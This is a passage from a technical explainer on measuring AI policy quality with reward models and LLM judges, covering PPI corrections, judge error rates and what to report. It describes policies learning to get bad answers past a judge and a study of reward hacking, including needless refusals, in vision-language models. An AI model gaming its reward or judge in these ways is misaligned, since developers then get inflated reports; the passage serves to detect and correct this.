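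If the differences between label and prediction have a standard deviation of 0.45, the correction has a standard error of 0.45/√400, or 0.0225. Averaging over the 10,000 predictions adds very little uncertainty, so the total standard error is about 0.023 and the 95% interval is about 0.53 to 0.61. The human labels alone would have given 0.56 with a standard error of about 0.025. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 10,000 scored answers reduced the uncertainty about as much as 80 extra human labels would have.

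The correction matters far more than the small gain in precision. Without the correction, the developer would have reported 0.80 with a margin of error of less than 0.01. Experiments have found the same false precision. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports that 95% intervals computed from an LLM judge's raw scores missed the true value in all 50 runs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared translation systems using an LLM metric called GEMBA. The metric's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time, while intervals from PPI contained it close to 95% of the time.

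Newer versions of PPI give the scores a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar r_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar r_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the reward model's scores. The best λ depends on how strongly the scores and labels are correlated. In the example it is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 0.022. The weight also adjusts for differences in scale, so the developer doesn't have to convert the reward model's scores first. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone, however poor the reward model is.

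### The labels must come from the policy being judged

An old correction can be wrong for a newly trained policy, though reusing it avoids the expense of collecting new labels. Suppose people accepted half of the starting policy's answers and the reward model's average prediction for them was also 0.50, so the correction was zero. Applying it to the final policy would leave the estimate at 0.80, even though people accept only about 57% of that policy's answers. Optimisation has moved the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, and the old labels contain few of those.

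Landesberg and Narayan tested how well a score correction carries over between five policies on nearly 5,000 chatbot prompts, using GPT-5's scores as the true reward. The correction learned on a base policy worked for three of the others, including one built on a stronger model. For a policy set up to be unhelpful, it overestimated quality by 0.31. They propose labelling a small sample from each new policy and testing whether the average remaining error is zero. If the test fails, the developer either learns a new correction or reports no absolute figure.

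With only 100 labels, however, the test would usually fail to detect an error of 0.05, because the standard error is 0.045 when differences vary as much as in the example. Also, none of the five policies had been trained against the judge, and such training would probably cause larger shifts than most changes of model or prompt.

Another kind of correction makes reuse especially tempting. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that a judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it rejects. For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the true share of good answers as

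$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{share accepted} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the judge accepts 90% of good answers, rejects 70% of bad ones and accepts 72% of all answers, the estimated share of good answers is (0.72 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 70%. The first two rates look like fixed properties of the judge, so measuring them once seems enough.

Training the policy can change the judge's error rates. Suppose 70% of the policy's answers are still good, but it now writes its bad answers in a way that gets 60% of them past the judge instead of 30%. The judge then accepts 81% of all answers, and applying the formula with the old error rates gives an estimate of 85%. The policy appears to have improved by 15 points when it hasn't improved. The formula has enlarged the error, since the share of answers the judge accepted rose by only 9 points.

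*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this enlargement grows as the denominator, Youden's J, shrinks. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. A comparison that used the same rates for both models favored the wrong one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. This requires labeled answers from each model, which removes much of the saving expected from reusing the rates.

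### Comparing two systems

To compare two policies, people should judge both policies' answers to the same prompts. PPI then uses how much better people find one answer than the other and how much higher the reward model scores it. Taking the difference between scores also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's score. In the translation data that Gao, Sicilia and Shi used, giving the two systems separate prompts increased the variance of the PPI estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

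With many unlabelled answers, the share of human labels that a metric saves is roughly

$$\text{share saved} \approx \rho^2$$

where ρ is the correlation between the human differences and the metric's differences. In the six translation datasets, this correlation averaged only 0.17 to 0.25 across all metrics and pairs of systems. A correlation of 0.25 saves about 6% of the labels. Some metrics did considerably better, and MetricX narrowed the intervals much more than the word-counting metric BLEU.

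The standard PPI test can produce too many false positives when samples are very small. In simulations with 20 labels and no real difference between the systems, it found a difference up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A *permutation test*, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the differences, stayed close to 5%. It assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

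### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove that the modest savings aren't a weakness of PPI. When both the labels and the judge's verdicts are yes-or-no, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make n random labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is now the correlation between labels and verdicts. The limit holds however many answers the judge grades.

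They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed, so a developer who needs 1,000 labels without a judge will still need at least 500 with one.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 85 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 90% of the time, but half of the answers it rejects are right. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels, ρ², is about 0.20, so each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth about 1.25 labels used alone. A judge that accepted every answer would also be correct 90% of the time, but it would save no human labels.

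On a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, the savings factor stayed below two except when the best models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the limit of two still applies to PPI under a similar condition. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when plenty of data is available to train a specialised evaluator.

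Human preference labels usually record which answer won, so a judge may be right more often than the policy wins, and the limit of two need not apply. The savings in labels can still be small. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of chatbot comparisons, excluding ties. If wins and losses are equally common and the judge's errors fall evenly on both, ρ² is about 0.13, and adding the judge's scores to 400 labels gives the precision of about 460 labels, though a newer judge may do better.

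Training a policy against the reward model tends to reduce the saving in human labels further. The policy learns to write answers that all score highly, including bad ones, so the scores become less useful for telling good answers from bad. If the correlation between scores and human labels fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the share of labels saved would fall from 36% to 4%. PPI would still correct the average, but almost all the information would come from the human labels.

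### Check the answers that the reward prefers

Human labels can also show whether gains in the reward model's score come from good answers or bad ones. Yao and colleagues measured this in vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward was +3 for refusing a risky question and -3 for answering it, and +1.5 for answering a harmless question and -1.5 for refusing it. A model that couldn't tell whether a question was risky would therefore score higher on average by refusing whenever the chance that it was risky exceeded one third.

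A judge with 235 billion parameters labelled each answer as hacked or not, counting needless refusals and generic replies as hacked. Yao and colleagues compared two rates:

- the *reward hacking rate*, which is the share of all the trained model's answers that are hacked
- the *newly rewarded failure rate*, which is the same share among only those answers that the training reward scores above the starting model's answer to the same prompt

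If training led to 300 hacked answers out of 1,000, the overall hacking rate would be 30%. If the reward model preferred 600 of the trained model's answers and 240 of those were hacked, the rate among preferred answers would be 40%, compared with 15% among the other 400. A higher reward would then be a warning sign, because the preferred answers would be more than twice as likely to be hacked.

With the simplest reward, the overall rate was 42.6% for the smallest model and 18.3% for the largest. A better reward, which also compared each answer with a reference answer, lowered these figures to 25.5% and 11.9%. In all four cases the second rate was higher than the first, but the gap was smaller with the better reward.

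The comparison alone doesn't establish Yao and colleagues' conclusion that training created new failures, because the starting model's answer to the same prompt may already have been bad. Labelling both answers would show whether it was. The judge also belonged to the same model series as the policies, and in the chart experiments it supplied part of one training reward. A developer can instead calculate both rates from human labels, as long as the sample includes enough answers that the reward prefers.

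Labelling both answers also shows how many got worse, even when the average improves. With the better reward, the largest model's average rating rose by 0.22 points on the ten-point scale, but 26.4% of its answers were worse than the starting model's.

### What to report

A published result should give the raw score, say how the reward model was used to produce the policy, and give the estimate of human acceptance with its uncertainty. In the invented example, the developer could write: "The average reward-model score was 0.80, and the same model supplied the training reward. We estimate that humans would accept 57% of the final policy's answers (95% interval 53% to 61%), based on a random sample of 400 that people labelled." The developer could also publish the labelled answers and their scores so that others can check the correction.

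How much evidence a developer needs depends on what the score is for and whether it helped to shape the answers.

| Use of the score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems that it didn't help to build | Good accuracy on similar prompts and answers, and human comparisons where the scores are close |
| Filtering training data | A comparison with randomly chosen data, graded by a held-out evaluator and, on a sample, by people |
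| Choosing a checkpoint | A held-out score for every checkpoint, and human comparisons of the leading few |
| Reporting how good a system is in absolute terms | Human labels from that system, with a PPI correction |
| Grading answers that it selected by best-of-n | Human comparisons of selected and unselected answers to the same prompts |
| Grading a policy trained on it | Human labels from the final policy and its starting point, a held-out score, and a check of the answers that the reward prefers |
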